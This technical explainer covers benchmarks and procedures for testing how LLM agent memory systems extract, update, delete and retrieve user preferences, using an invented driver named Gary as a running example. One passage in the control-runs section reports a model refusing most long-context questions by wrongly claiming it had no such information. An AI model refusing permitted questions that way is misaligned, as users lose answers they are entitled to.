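Mem0 originally extracted facts and updated its memory in separate steps. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant et al., 2025) describes a model that reads each new pair of messages, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages, and lists facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system fetches the ten most similar memories. The model then chooses ADD for a new fact, UPDATE to add complementary detail to an existing memory, DELETE for a memory that the new fact contradicts, or NOOP (no operation) if nothing needs to change. Because the system searches automatically, the model doesn't have to decide when to search, but it also can't search again if the ten results miss the relevant memory.

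In *UNI-MEM*, Xia, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the model control of that search. Their manager, a model whose only job is to run the memory, has separate tools named `memory_search`, `create_memory`, `update_memory` and `delete_memory`, and calls `finish_event` when it has finished with a piece of dialogue. To change or delete a record, the manager must supply its identifier. The software rejects any write unless the manager has received a search result, even an empty one, in an earlier step for the same piece of dialogue. This rule would have prevented the skipped search in Gary's example, but it doesn't prevent a search with the wrong words.

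Searching the store doesn't guarantee a correct change to it either. In one case, the store listed a woman named Jolene as married, and she later explained that she was not. The untrained 4-billion-parameter manager created a new record and left the old one in place, while a version trained for the task found the old record and updated it.

*CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also trains a small manager, but this manager has no delete operation. It can append, replace or rewrite text in a user's core profile, and it can add, update, merge or skip events. To remove Gary's withdrawn rule about the navigation voice, it would have to rewrite the profile.

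| Design | New preference | Changed preference | Withdrawn preference | How the model finds the old record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value store, Chen and colleagues | `memory_add` | `memory_add` with the same key | `memory_remove` | List of keys, then its own search |
| Recursive summary, Chen and colleagues | Rewrite the text | Rewrite the text | Rewrite without it | The whole text is in the prompt |
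| Mem0 in 2025, Chhikara and colleagues | ADD | UPDATE or DELETE | DELETE | Automatic search for ten similar memories |
| UNI-MEM, Xia and colleagues | `create_memory` | `update_memory` | `delete_memory` | Its own search, required before any write |
| CMI-Mem, Wang and colleagues | Add or append | Update, replace, merge or rewrite | No delete operation | Automatic search for the most similar entries |

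### Overwriting the old value or marking it as superseded

Suppose that on day 20 Gary says the change to white was a mistake and asks for his previous colour. The key-value store no longer contains it, because `memory_add` erased "blue" on day 9.

Qin and Lu built a store that keeps the old value, marks it as superseded and links it to the value that replaced it. An ordinary search returns only the current value, but the store can follow the link back after a retraction. They tested this with 140 cases in which a wrong update replaced a correct value and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original. Their store recovered the original every time it had recorded the wrong update. A version that deleted replaced values never did because it had no copy left, so a plain archive of all the messages is a more useful comparison. The archive recovered the original in 97.9% of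 cases when the retraction came straight away and in 92.0% when 32 unrelated events came in between.

An archive without marks does worse when a fact changes many times. In another test, an object moved up to eight times, and the model had to say where it ended up. With eight moves, a model that read the ten most similar messages was right 25% of the time, and one that read a store updated after each move was right 100% of the time. Adding a sequence number to each message raised the first model's accuracy to 64.3%, and presenting the right messages in order raised it to 94.3%. The information was there, but the small reading model (4 billion parameters) could not sort it. A stronger reader would probably narrow the gap.

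Marking old values works only if the system detects the change. On 78 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, Qin and Lu's store of current values reached 52.6% accuracy, below the 69.2% they got by searching the original turns. The small model doing the extraction had missed many changes that users mentioned in passing. With a 35-billion-parameter model instead, accuracy rose to 61.5%. VehicleMemBench also embeds its preferences in passing remarks.

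Mem0, by contrast, stopped updating memories in April 2026 and now only adds records. Its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwrites sometimes erased important details and deletions removed information that mattered later. Its developer documentation says that a new fact is now stored beside the old one, and the search has to rank the current one first. The company reports that its LongMemEval score on questions about updated facts rose from 79.5% to 93.6%. The same release also changed the search method, so the gain can't be credited to add-only writing.

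Add-only storage is risky for a driver's preferences because, after a correction, the false record stays in the store beside the right one. Testers should report the version of any product they test, because Mem0 results from before April 2026 come from a different write procedure.

### Settings that change what ends up in the store

**Chunk size** is the amount of dialogue the system receives at once, and the evidence on it conflicts. *TiMem* (2026) compared chunks of one, two, four and eight turns on LoCoMo, and answers got worse as the chunks grew. *Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) joined several LongMemEval sessions together to imitate longer conversations. Mem0 then stored fewer and shorter records, and its answers became less accurate. But in *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark built on healthcare conversations, larger chunks generally helped, though not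 steadily, apparently because they kept related medical details together. A day is a sensible chunk for car preferences, since Gary's complaint and the condition attached to it are likely to fall in the same conversation. If some days are very long, the tester should repeat part of the test with smaller chunks.

*IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests agents that look up information in digital models of buildings, gave three memory systems either the user's messages alone, those messages plus the final answers, or everything including reasoning and tool output. User messages alone worked best and took about 900 tokens per task, compared with 167,000 for everything. With the full record, the agent often wrote no memory file. The paper attributes the result partly to its own design, in which the useful facts came from the user. Storing the assistant's statements matters when users ask what the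 assistant said. Mem0 reports that its score on such questions rose from 46.4% to 98.2% after a release that began to store those statements on equal terms with the user's. In VehicleMemBench, only the vehicle's occupants speak, so all the dialogue has to be stored.

In some designs, the assistant writes its own notes. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), for example, uses a system prompt that tells the model to take notes after a user criticises its work. In others, a separate manager model writes the notes and another model answers. Xia and colleagues compared stores written by a manager model before and after training, keeping the search policy and the answering model the same. Accuracy on LoCoMo was 76.6% with the untrained manager's store and 84.8% with the trained manager's. In the key-value and summary runs by Chen and colleagues, each tested model built its own store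 and then read it. To separate writing from reading, a tester can have one model write the stores for all the readers.

In *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Qwen3-32B, different note-taking instructions and measured how well the notes helped it with later tasks.

| Instruction for the writer | Personalisation tasks | Problem-solving tasks |
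|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34.2% | 46.5% |
| "Extract useful information", with no further detail | 58.8% | 48.8% |
| Mem0's prompt, aimed at preferences and personal facts | 73.3% | 46.0% |
| ReasoningBank's prompt, aimed at strategies and lessons from failure | 50.7% | 50.7% |

Changing only the prompt moved the personalisation score by more than 22 points. The prompts by Chen and colleagues are even narrower, listing the car, conditions, conflicts between users and corrections as things to capture. Some of the apparent advantage of a memory design may therefore come from a better-informed prompt. The same problem arises when comparing scenario-specific with general-purpose memory.

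A narrow instruction may also lead a model to discard too much. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared ways of extracting memories and got its most stable results from broad extraction that kept context. But models also record too much. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark, such as being anxious or disliking numbers, in a chat about something else. Five models then wrote notes on the chat, and 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned the trait. One irritable comment about a bright panel may likewise be stored as a permanent preference. For only one of the models, DeepSeek, did notes that mentioned the trait clearly make later answers leave out more important information than notes from the same chat without the remark.

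### Cost and interrupted runs

Chen and colleagues needed about 1,000 to 1,500 model calls to run all 500 requests without memory, or two to three per request. With a memory system, the total often exceeded 5,000, and they attribute most of the increase to building and updating the store. An extra 3,500 to 4,000 calls over 50 histories is 70 to 80 per history, close to one for each of the 82 events.

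The number of calls understates the processing needed by systems that reread a lot of text. To store a 100,000-token conversation, the systems measured by Cai and colleagues read between 2 times that many tokens (Mem0) and 21 times (A-Mem, which links its notes to one another). In *HABIT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether memory systems can infer habits from weak evidence, A-Mem took 54.6 hours and 107.8 million tokens to build stores for 32 users. Answering the questions took 13 minutes and 3.4 million tokens. Trying another chunk size or prompt means building the stores again.

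Different histories can run in parallel, but the days within each history must run in order. Chen and colleagues warn that an interruption during this phase may affect the results. If a call fails on day 9 and the script moves on to day 10, Gary's panel stays blue instead of changing to white, and the final score counts a network error as a memory failure. Repeating day 9 usually just writes "white" again in a key-value store, but it can create duplicates in an add-only store. The safe course is to restore the copy saved after day 8 and run day 9 again from the beginning.

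Published scores can leave out some requests. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 57.37% with the key-value store, which is impossible with 500 requests because each would be worth 0.2 points. The overall score and all five category scores fit a total of 448 requests. The other 52 may be missing because of failed runs. Scores for the other systems running on Gemini fit 497 to 500 requests, so the key-value result covers a somewhat different set of tasks. A test report should state how many histories finished the write phase and how many requests each score includes.

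## Checking what was stored, updated and removed

The write phase leaves a copy of the store for each day. Before asking the assistant anything, a tester can compare each copy with the records the store should hold at that point. This catches storage errors even when the assistant later answers correctly. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that built their own stores and then answered questions from them. The best, Kimi-K3, answered 74.9% of the questions correctly, although it had extracted only 18.6% of the records that annotators considered worth keeping.

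### A correct store for every session

Tao and colleagues had a model write 4,000 series of conversations between a user and an assistant, and annotated each series only after its dialogue was complete. Nine people worked full time for two months checking the records against the dialogue. They kept 3,065 series, averaging 17 sessions each. In VehicleMemBench, the script came before the dialogue, and annotators had to repair events that the dialogue had distorted. Annotating finished dialogue avoids that mismatch but requires far more reading.

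The correct store after session t is

G_t = ((G_{t−1} ∪ C_t) \ L_t) ∪ A_t

where C_t is the set of records worth extracting from the session, L_t the records to delete and A_t the records to add in their place. The store starts empty. On day 9, L contains Gary's blue panel, A contains a white panel at night, and C might contain the fact that blue bothers his eyes. On day 14, L contains the rule about the navigation voice and A is empty, because nothing replaces it.

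The benchmark tests extraction and updating separately. For extraction, the model receives one session and lists what to keep. For updating, it is given the session, the correct earlier store and the correct new records, and it lists the records to delete and add. Because these inputs are correct, a mistake in an earlier session can't lower the score for the current one.

### Separate scores for additions and deletions

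Let TP be the number of operations that match the annotated ones, FP the number that match nothing in the annotation, and FN the number of annotated operations that the model missed. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

unsafe-deletion rate = FP / (TP + FP), counting deletions only

The unsafe-deletion rate is the share of the model's deletions that removed something it should have kept. If the model deletes nothing, the rate is undefined.

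Suppose that a month of drives with Gary and Nora calls for 20 additions and 4 deletions. The model makes 20 additions, 18 of them correct. It also deletes five records, the withdrawn rule about the navigation voice and four that are still valid, including Nora's seat setting. Three outdated records, including Gary's blue panel, stay in the store.

| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
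| Additions | 18 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Deletions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Both counted together | 19 | 6 | 5 | 76% | 79% | 0.78 |

The combined F1 is 0.78 even though four of the five deletions removed valid information. Tao and colleagues therefore calculate F1 separately for additions and deletions and average the two, which gives 0.56 here. The average still hides the difference between the two scores, so a report should give both, along with the unsafe-deletion rate, which is 80% in this case.

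Real models did worse than this invented one. The average of the two F1 scores was 18.6% for the 16 open-weight models and 24.5% for the four proprietary ones. Their unsafe-deletion rates averaged 84.1% and 78.1%, respectively. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate, at 62.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B the highest, at 98.5%. Kimi-K3 had a deletion F1 of 40.9% and an unsafe-deletion rate of 67.8%, which implies that it made about 56% of the necessary deletions but removed about two valid records for each correct deletion.

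Two features of the scoring affect these rates in opposite directions. The update test covers only the 20,590 sessions in which something should change. In the other 60% of sessions, the model should leave the store unchanged, but a deletion there would not count against it. The scorer also matches deletions by record number. If a model merges two records into one and deletes the originals, it loses no information, but its deletions count as unsafe unless the annotators made the same merge.

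In the extraction test, the models mostly recorded too little. Open-weight models averaged 54.0% precision and 15.1% recall, and their final stores held a median of about 75 records, compared with 324 in the correct stores.

### Extraction, updating and answering in HaluMem

DyadMem tests language models with its own prompts. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had earlier applied the same idea to complete memory systems in *HaluMem*. They generated dialogues for 20 invented users, about 160,000 tokens per user, and annotated 14,948 memories and 3,467 questions. After each session, they used GPT-4o to score extraction, updating or question answering, depending on what the session tested.

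Extraction recall is the share of annotated memories that the system recorded. A separate accuracy score measures how much of what the system recorded is true, including memories outside the annotated list. For each annotated update, the researchers fetched the ten most similar memories from the store and judged whether the change had been made correctly, wrongly or not at all. The update score therefore depends partly on how well that search works.

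| System | Memories extracted | Recorded memories that were accurate | Updates correct | Updates missed | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | not measurable | not measurable | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

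Zep has no extraction scores because its interface could not list all the memories from a session. A tester who wants to score what systems store has to check that each system can list these memories before choosing which ones to compare.

Almost every failed update was an omission, and wrong updates made up about 1% or less. Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute the omissions mainly to poor extraction, since a system can't update a memory it never recorded. They caution against reading much into the low rate of wrong updates, because so few cases reached the update stage.

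Question accuracy varied much less than the update scores, partly because 828 of the questions are about something the user never mentioned, and a system with an empty store can answer those correctly. A second version of the test adds unrelated factual and mathematical exchanges until each history reaches about a million tokens. On this version, Mem0's extraction recall fell from 42.9% to 3.2%, but it still answered 28.1% of the questions correctly.

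The dialogues also contain 2,648 false memories, which the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. Memobase ignored 80.8% of them and MemOS 44.9%, but Memobase's result isn't impressive because it also ignored most of the true memories. MemOS scored highest on extraction recall, updating and answers. Seven of the nine HaluMem researchers also co-wrote the paper that introduced MemOS, which doesn't invalidate the scores, but an independent replication would be useful.

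### Starting from a correct store or from the model's own

A test of updating can begin each step with the correct store or with whatever the model produced in the previous step. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, did both. Their benchmark, MemTransit, has 5,422 examples, each with a store, a new statement and the correct result. Five actions are possible, illustrated here with Gary:

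- Append: he states a new preference.
- Revise: he moves from blue to white, and the blue record goes into a history list.
- Ignore: he repeats something that the store already contains.
- Reject: Nora says he likes 24°C, and the evidence shows that he doesn't.
- Defer: Nora thinks he may want a dimmer panel, and nobody has confirmed it.

The last three leave the accepted facts unchanged, so a test of only Gary's current preferences can't tell them apart. MemTransit distinguishes them by also comparing a list of pending claims and a list of superseded or rejected ones. It counts a store as correct only if all three lists match the annotation exactly.

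The researchers compared MemTact, their own trained method, with adapted versions of five others, including MemGPT and Mem0. All ran on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often the store was exactly right when each method continued from its own output.

| Updates so far | MemTact | The other five methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 54.8–63.5% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 50.7–56.6% |
| 50 | 43.5% | 32.7–36.4% |
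| 100 | 31.2% | 15.1–24.2% |
| 200 | 14.8% | 4.8–10.3% |

The first row is the single-step score. Xiao and colleagues explain how one error leads to the next. If a model misses a correction, it keeps the old value. When the user repeats the correction, the model should revise its store, whereas a model that had stored the correction the first time should ignore the repetition. Similarly, a model that missed Gary's change to white on day 9 gets another chance if he mentions it again, provided that it doesn't mistake the remark for a repetition of what it has already stored.

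A method's rank after one update does not predict its rank after many. Mem0's adaptation had the lowest score after one update and the highest of the five rivals after 200. Exact matching is also a strict standard that doesn't closely track answer quality. When the researchers tested the updated stores with questions, the six methods scored between 75.1 and 78.8 out of 100. Mem0's adaptation came second overall and first on questions about updated facts, with 41.9 to MemTact's 39.3. Testers should therefore use the sequential test to measure how long a store stays reliable, and a separate test to measure how much its errors affect answers.

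*MemDoctor* (2026) tests how much memory errors matter by planting them and tracking what happens. In an agent that remembers both images and text, 80% of distorted records and 65% of omissions remained at the end of the dialogue. A distorted record raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 when other records or saved images did. The experiment covered only 20 scenes and one model, but it suggests a reason to keep some of the original dialogue alongside the model's notes.

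Memories used to solve problems, rather than to remember users, can also deteriorate. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent kept rewriting its lessons, and its score fell from 58.5% to 38.5% on 33 tasks it could solve without any memory. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) describes a size-limited store in which notes on later subjects displaced useful earlier ones. Performance on held-out engineering questions rose, then fell back towards the level without memory. A single check at the end would have missed the rise and made the memory look useless. Scoring every daily copy shows when the decline began.

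### Records that lose a condition

A record can be wrong from the start, even if later updates leave it intact. *MemFail* tests this with rules of the form "this person does B only when C". One invented character, Thorne, builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system stored that he builds them and that he keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model answered "probably not", but the correct answer was "no". If Gary's rule lost its condition in the same way, it would become "Gary likes the navigation voice muted", and his assistant would mute the voice on every trip.

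The easy version of the test states the whole rule in one sentence. The hard version spreads it over three sentences, with other sentences in between, and avoids words such as "if" and "only when". All four memory systems lost or altered details in the hard version. A baseline that stored every conversation word for word couldn't lose anything, but it did poorly on questions that required several scattered facts. Giving the systems a stronger internal model did not generally help.

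Another test checks for the opposite error, treating compatible preferences as contradictions. For example, a user says in three separate conversations that they like fedoras, then beanies, then bucket hats. A system that treats each statement as a correction of the last would keep only the preference for bucket hats. In most failures on this test, however, the records were intact but the search didn't find them.

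To classify a failure, an LLM judge first looks for any trace of the fact in the store. It records a storage failure if there is none, and a summary failure if there is a trace but an essential detail is missing. On 100 manually graded examples, the judge agreed with the human label for 98.4% of the individual memories. The two labels are still easy to confuse. In one case, the store said that a cat, Pixel, watches birds from a windowsill but not that it does so only in the kitchen. *MemFail* lists this as a storage failure, but under the judge's rule it is a summary failure. Testers lose little by merging the two labels and reporting only that the store lacked the condition.

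### What a limited store should have kept

DyadMem expects a store to contain everything on the annotators' list, however long. Many real stores have a size limit, and then the useful comparison is with the best store that would have fitted. Bhargava and Barrento (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, calculate that best store exactly. For each test case they fix the conversation, the possible ways of recording each part of it, the length of each record, the facts that future questions will need, and a storage budget. The value of a store X is

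F(X) = Σ_r w_r × min(1, Σ_{u∈X} a_ur)

Here r runs over the needed facts, w_r is the importance of fact r, and a_ur is how fully record u covers it, from 0 to 1. The minimum keeps a second copy of the same fact from increasing F(X). The final score is F(X) divided by the highest value any store within the budget could reach.

Suppose the budget is 12 words. Answering future questions will require knowing that Gary's night panel is white (weight 2), that blue is out of date (weight 1) and that the navigation voice is muted when his daughter is in the car (weight 1). A system that copies a 12-word remark from day 9 covers the first two facts and has no room for the third, so its value is 3. The best store contains "night panel now white, no longer blue" and "navigation voice muted with daughter", also 12 words, for a value of 4. The system therefore scores 3/4, or 0.75.

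The example also shows why it is worth using space to record changes. Bhargava and Barrento describe a traveller who was vegetarian and is now pescatarian. A store could hold the old fact, the new one, a "tombstone" (a record saying that the old fact no longer holds) or a combined entry that records the change. When they removed the tombstone and combined-entry options from their generated cases, the best possible store reached only 52% to 82% of the original optimum, depending on the budget.

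They then exported the stores of three real systems for 87 cases based on LongMemEval-style conversations and cut each store to 100 words. Mem0's records scored 0.43 when a heuristic picked the most important-looking ones, but 0.89 when the researchers used the answers to pick the best subset. Mem0 had extracted most of what mattered, but the heuristic left much of it out. Letta's records scored 0.73 with the heuristic and 0.77 with the best subset. A-Mem scored zero because none of its full notes fitted into 100 words. These results reflect the cut more than the products, which wrote their records without being given the limit.

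### Whether a correct store presumes one way of writing

All these scores depend on a hand-written list of expected memories, and two careful people would write different lists. One might store "Gary wants a white panel at night because blue bothers his eyes" as a single memory, while another might split it into a preference and a reason. A scorer that compared the texts would mark one of them wrong.

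Matching by meaning removes most of this problem. Tao and colleagues convert each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and score the similarity of two records, with a maximum of 1. They count scores of 0.82 or above as matches and reject scores below 0.67. For scores in between, a second model must agree that each record implies the other. One long record may match several short ones. Chen, Niu and colleagues instead use a judge and give half credit for a partly extracted memory.

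Another approach does not use the list of records. *MemAudit* (2026), unrelated to Bhargava and Barrento's work despite the name, gives each simulated user a hidden profile with 31 attributes. After the conversations, it tries to reconstruct the profile from whatever the system stored, in any form. *EvalMem* has a judge look for the needed facts among the system's own records. Xiao and colleagues could require exact matches only because a shared program wrote every record in a fixed form. Their method therefore can't test products that store records in their own wording.

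Meaning-based matching can still fail when sentences differ by one word, because their embeddings can be very similar. DyadMem's scorer normally does no further check when similarity is 0.82 or above, so "Gary likes a white panel" might pass for "Gary likes a white panel at night", which is the fault that *MemFail* tests for. Testers should check values, conditions and negations separately, using rules where possible.

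People also disagree about borderline paraphrases. Bhargava and Barrento dropped 13 of 100 cases as ambiguous. In the remaining cases, two annotators judged 1,975 pairs of records and facts and disagreed on 162, mostly where a model had found no match but one annotator had. Gemini agreed with the annotators' shared verdict 93% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with human labels only 74% to 81% of the time. The package-writing methods ranked the same under either model, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than absolute scores.

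No matching rule can settle which records belong on the annotators' list. In DyadMem, a true record that the annotators left out counts as an error, which is probably one reason precision was only 54%. Kimi-K3 extracted under a fifth of the listed records but still scored 74.9% on the questions, which suggests that many of the listed records were not needed for the answers. Some of its answers may also have been guesses, and the paper gives no scores for a run without memory, which would show how many.

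The same objection applies to operations. An add-only system such as the current Mem0 never deletes records, so its deletion F1 is zero even if its search always puts the newest record first. For such a system, the tester can compare the correct store with the records the system presents as current, and use a behavioural test to check whether the assistant stops acting on a withdrawn preference.

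## Freezing the memory and querying it through read-only tools

After the write phase, the tester sends requests that the assistant must read its store to carry out. If the assistant can also write to the store, each request may alter the records that the next one depends on. VehicleMemBench and several other benchmarks therefore switch to a read-only store, which the assistant can only list and search.

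### How one request can spoil the next

Suppose ten requests share the history of Gary and Nora, all dated day 31, and the store correctly says that Gary wants a white panel at night. In request 3, Gary asks for a red panel for a Halloween party. In request 7, he says "set the panel for tonight's drive". An assistant that still has its write tools might respond to request 3 by calling `memory_add("Gary_night_panel_color", "red")`, which erases "white". It then sets the panel to red in request 7 and fails. If the tester had sent request 7 first, the assistant would have passed it.

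A stray write can also raise the score. While handling request 2, the assistant might work out what Gary means by his "calming atmosphere" and save the answer, which makes request 8 easier. Either way, the score depends partly on the order of the requests, which has nothing to do with how well the system recorded the history.

Stray writes also do harm on average. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports that agents allowed to choose whether to keep, delete or merge their records of past episodes mostly kept them, and did better than agents forced to merge. The paper notes that many agents update their memory after every interaction on the assumption that an update is at worst neutral, which these results contradict.

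A tester could avoid order effects by building a new store for every request, but copying a finished store is much faster. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) built a new store for each question in LongMemEval, where every question has its own history. Mem0 needed about two hours and more than 1,000 model calls to store one history, and the comparison with Mem0 covers only 88 of the 500 questions. All 500 would have taken about 1,000 hours, run one after another. In VehicleMemBench, where ten requests share a history, rebuilding the store for each request would mean running the write phase ten times instead of once. The rebuilt stores might also differ from one another, because a model doesn't always write the same notes about the same dialogue, whereas copies of a finished store are identical.

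### The query phase as a procedure

1. Wait for any background processing to finish, then save a snapshot, a complete copy of the store and its search index.
2. Withdraw the tools that add, update and remove records, and switch off automatic writing. Some systems, including the 2025 version of Mem0, write without a tool call, so the tester has to keep the test conversation away from them.
3. Leave the tools for listing and searching.
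4. Run each request in its own session, with no text from earlier requests. Start each one from the snapshot, with the car in its initial state and the same simulated date.
5. Let the assistant work until it finishes or reaches a fixed limit, and log every call.
6. Compare the store with the snapshot. If anything has changed, discard the result, find the cause and run the request again.

In step 6, comparing only the records can miss changes in how the system ranks them. Running the same few searches before and after the request catches those changes.

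In VehicleMemBench, the key-value store has two tools during this phase. `memory_list()` returns all stored keys, and `memory_search(key)` returns the entries whose keys match exactly or approximately. The assistant doesn't see the car's 111 functions at first, but it can call `list_module_tools` to load the functions of a named device. A request ends when the model replies without calling a tool, or after ten rounds. The following invented trace completes Gary's example, with the store as it stood after day 14.

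| Round | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `memory_list()` | `Gary_night_panel_color` |
| 2 | `memory_search("Gary_night_panel_color")` | `white` |
| 3 | `list_module_tools("instrumentpanel")` | The panel's functions, including one that sets its colour |
| 4 | `carcontrol_instrumentpanel_set_color("white")` | Success, and the panel is white |
| 5 | No call. The assistant tells Gary that the panel is ready | The request ends |

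The store still holds one entry, so the next request starts from the same memory. If a wrong record had turned the panel blue, the unchanged snapshot would show that the error predated the request.

The recursive summary needs no search because its whole text goes into the model's instructions, so the assistant could skip rounds 1 and 2. Accordingly, in the results of Chen and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview averaged 4.6 calls per request with the summary and 6.1 with the key-value store. GPT-5 averaged 7.7 with the key-value store, which leaves little room under a limit of ten rounds. Testers should report how many requests reached the limit, because the limit rather than the memory may have caused some of the failures.

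### Freezing after every session, or on separate copies

VehicleMemBench freezes the store once, after the last dialogue day. DynaMem-Bench, the live-conversation benchmark in *EvalMem*, instead asks questions at the end of each session. Because the conversation continues afterwards, it sends the questions through a read-only channel that cannot affect the store or later sessions. The questions cover facts the user has just revealed, facts that change over time, and things that are outdated or that the user never said. A tester could ask for Gary's night colour after days 2, 9 and 14. If the answer on day 9 is still blue, the tester knows which update to inspect. Without the read-only channel, the system might store the question after day 2 as another conversation about a blue panel.

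Li and colleagues let the assistant write during a test. They run each probe, a short session that tests one preference, on an isolated copy of a frozen checkpoint and delete the copy afterwards. The copy contains the memory and the state of the simulated world, but no raw conversation from earlier sessions. This method suits an agent that sends messages or changes files, since the effects of those actions, like changes to memory, must not carry over. The agent also keeps its usual tools, whereas removing them could hamper one that takes notes while it works.

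Each user in MemPABench has 33 probes, five just before a preference changes and 28 after the last session. Li and colleagues run each probe three times from the same checkpoint, so differences between runs come from the query phase. These differences don't show how much the results would vary if the system rebuilt its memory.

A frozen store also lets a tester hide some of its records and see how the assistant performs without them. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) studied a memory shared by five users and seven agents. Some records are visible to everyone, and others only to one agent, to one user, or to one user working with one agent. After three rounds of learning, the researchers froze the store and gave the agents 20 new tasks. Each task included writing a summary document, and the users had earlier stated preferences about its filename, date format, sections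 and markup. The table gives the share of these preferences that the agents followed.

| Records visible to the agent | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| None | About 8% |
| Only those shared with everyone, or only those for that agent | 8–12% |
| Only that user's, across all agents | Up to 91% |
| All that the user and agent may read | 76–95%, depending on how the store was built |
| Another user's | 21–33% |
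| None, but the task restates the preferences | 99% |

Showing the agent another user's records left the rate of completed tasks about the same but removed most of the personalisation. The agent could still use the general knowledge in those records, but the preferences were useful only to their owner. Testers can run the same check for Gary by showing the assistant only Nora's records. If the panel still turns white, Gary's records weren't the reason.

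### What a frozen store cannot measure

Some systems improve their memory as they use it, and freezing the memory prevents this. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes REALM, which stores memories as a network of linked records. After each question, a model adds, strengthens or weakens links among the records just retrieved, without changing their text. These links guide later searches.

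With this process on, REALM's accuracy rose from 73.96% to 75.97% on LoCoMo (31 more correct answers out of 1,540) and from 62.98% to 65.11% on LongMemEval (ten more out of 470). Zep, the best rival on LongMemEval, scored 63.80%, so REALM beats it only with the updates. The LongMemEval gain probably overstates the benefit to real users, however. Each history has only one question, so the researchers generated one to six practice questions from the session that contains the answer, whereas real users wouldn't reliably ask about the right topic just before they needed it.

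Song and colleagues also shuffled the order of the LoCoMo questions several times, and accuracy barely changed. Order effects therefore seem small for this system, but it changes only the links between records. An assistant that can edit the records themselves, for example by replacing "white" with "red", can do more damage to its memory.

A frozen test also doesn't measure what the assistant could learn from the request itself. Suppose the panel turns blue on day 31 and Gary says "no, white". A good assistant would record the correction, but the tester deletes everything from that session. To measure this learning, the tester can add the exchange to the history as another dialogue day, let the system update its store, and freeze the store again before asking for the panel a second time.

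For a system like REALM, the tester can run the requests twice from the same snapshot, once with the store frozen and once with updates allowed, in several random orders. The difference between the two results is the effect of learning during use. The run with updates must not reveal the correct answers to the system unless a real user would. The multi-user experiment by Wang and colleagues combines both kinds of test. During its three learning rounds, a program grades each attempt before the attempt can change the store, and the frozen test follows.

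### Products whose store cannot be copied

A commercial assistant may keep its memory store on the company's servers, where testers can't copy it or turn off writing. They then have to find out how much access the product gives them. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) gives every test case a fresh store and feeds in the sessions in order. If a product has a search function that returns memories without answering, the researchers use only that function and pass the results to the same reading model for every system. Otherwise, they test the product end to end and document it separately, because its score also depends on its own answering model.

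The search-only option keeps the reply out of the product's memory, though the product may still log the search. If even this option is unavailable, a tester can create several accounts and give each one the same history. With ten requests and ten accounts, the tester can rotate the order so that each request comes first in one account, second in another, and so on. The ten first-position results are free of interference from other requests. Comparing them with results from later positions shows how much interference there is, although each account's memory store will differ slightly. A shorter version sends only one request to each new account. It needs the same number of histories but can't check for interference.

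If the product displays its stored memories, the tester should save the list before and after each request. Some products may hold information that the list doesn't show, so an unchanged list is weaker evidence than an unchanged copy of the full memory.

### Control runs

Success with a frozen memory store is hard to interpret without knowing how the same model does with no memory and with perfect memory. Three control runs help, all using the same requests, tools and limits as the main test.

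Wang found that GPT-4o-mini answered 2.2% of LongMemEval questions correctly without memory and 3.2% with random passages from the history, so merely having some text to read didn't help. On MemPABench, Li and colleagues found that models without memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time. A score of 50% would therefore be strong evidence of memory on LongMemEval but almost none on MemPABench.

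The full-history run, with the whole dialogue in the prompt, is a useful baseline for the memory system but not a reliable upper limit. Wang's tests on LongMemEval compared the full history with a simple search for ten passages of the original conversation, and the difference in results varied greatly by model.

| Model | Questions | Full history | Ten retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 49.8% | 47.2% |
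| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 70.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 14.0% | 44.7% |

With the full history, Claude Sonnet refused to answer 188 of the 300 questions, often replying that it had no such information. One of these questions asked for the name of a Spotify playlist, which was in the text. On 100 questions with the history cut to about 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose to 38%, well below the 61% the model achieved with retrieved passages. A memory system may therefore beat the full-history run because its store is good, or just because the model handles long prompts badly. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, so testers should repeat the run with their own models.

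The gold-memory run measures how well the model carries out requests when storage and search cannot fail. In VehicleMemBench, gold memory is also short, averaging 93 tokens, less than a third as long as Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's summaries. Part of the gap between the two runs may therefore come from irrelevant text in the summaries rather than missing or outdated preferences.

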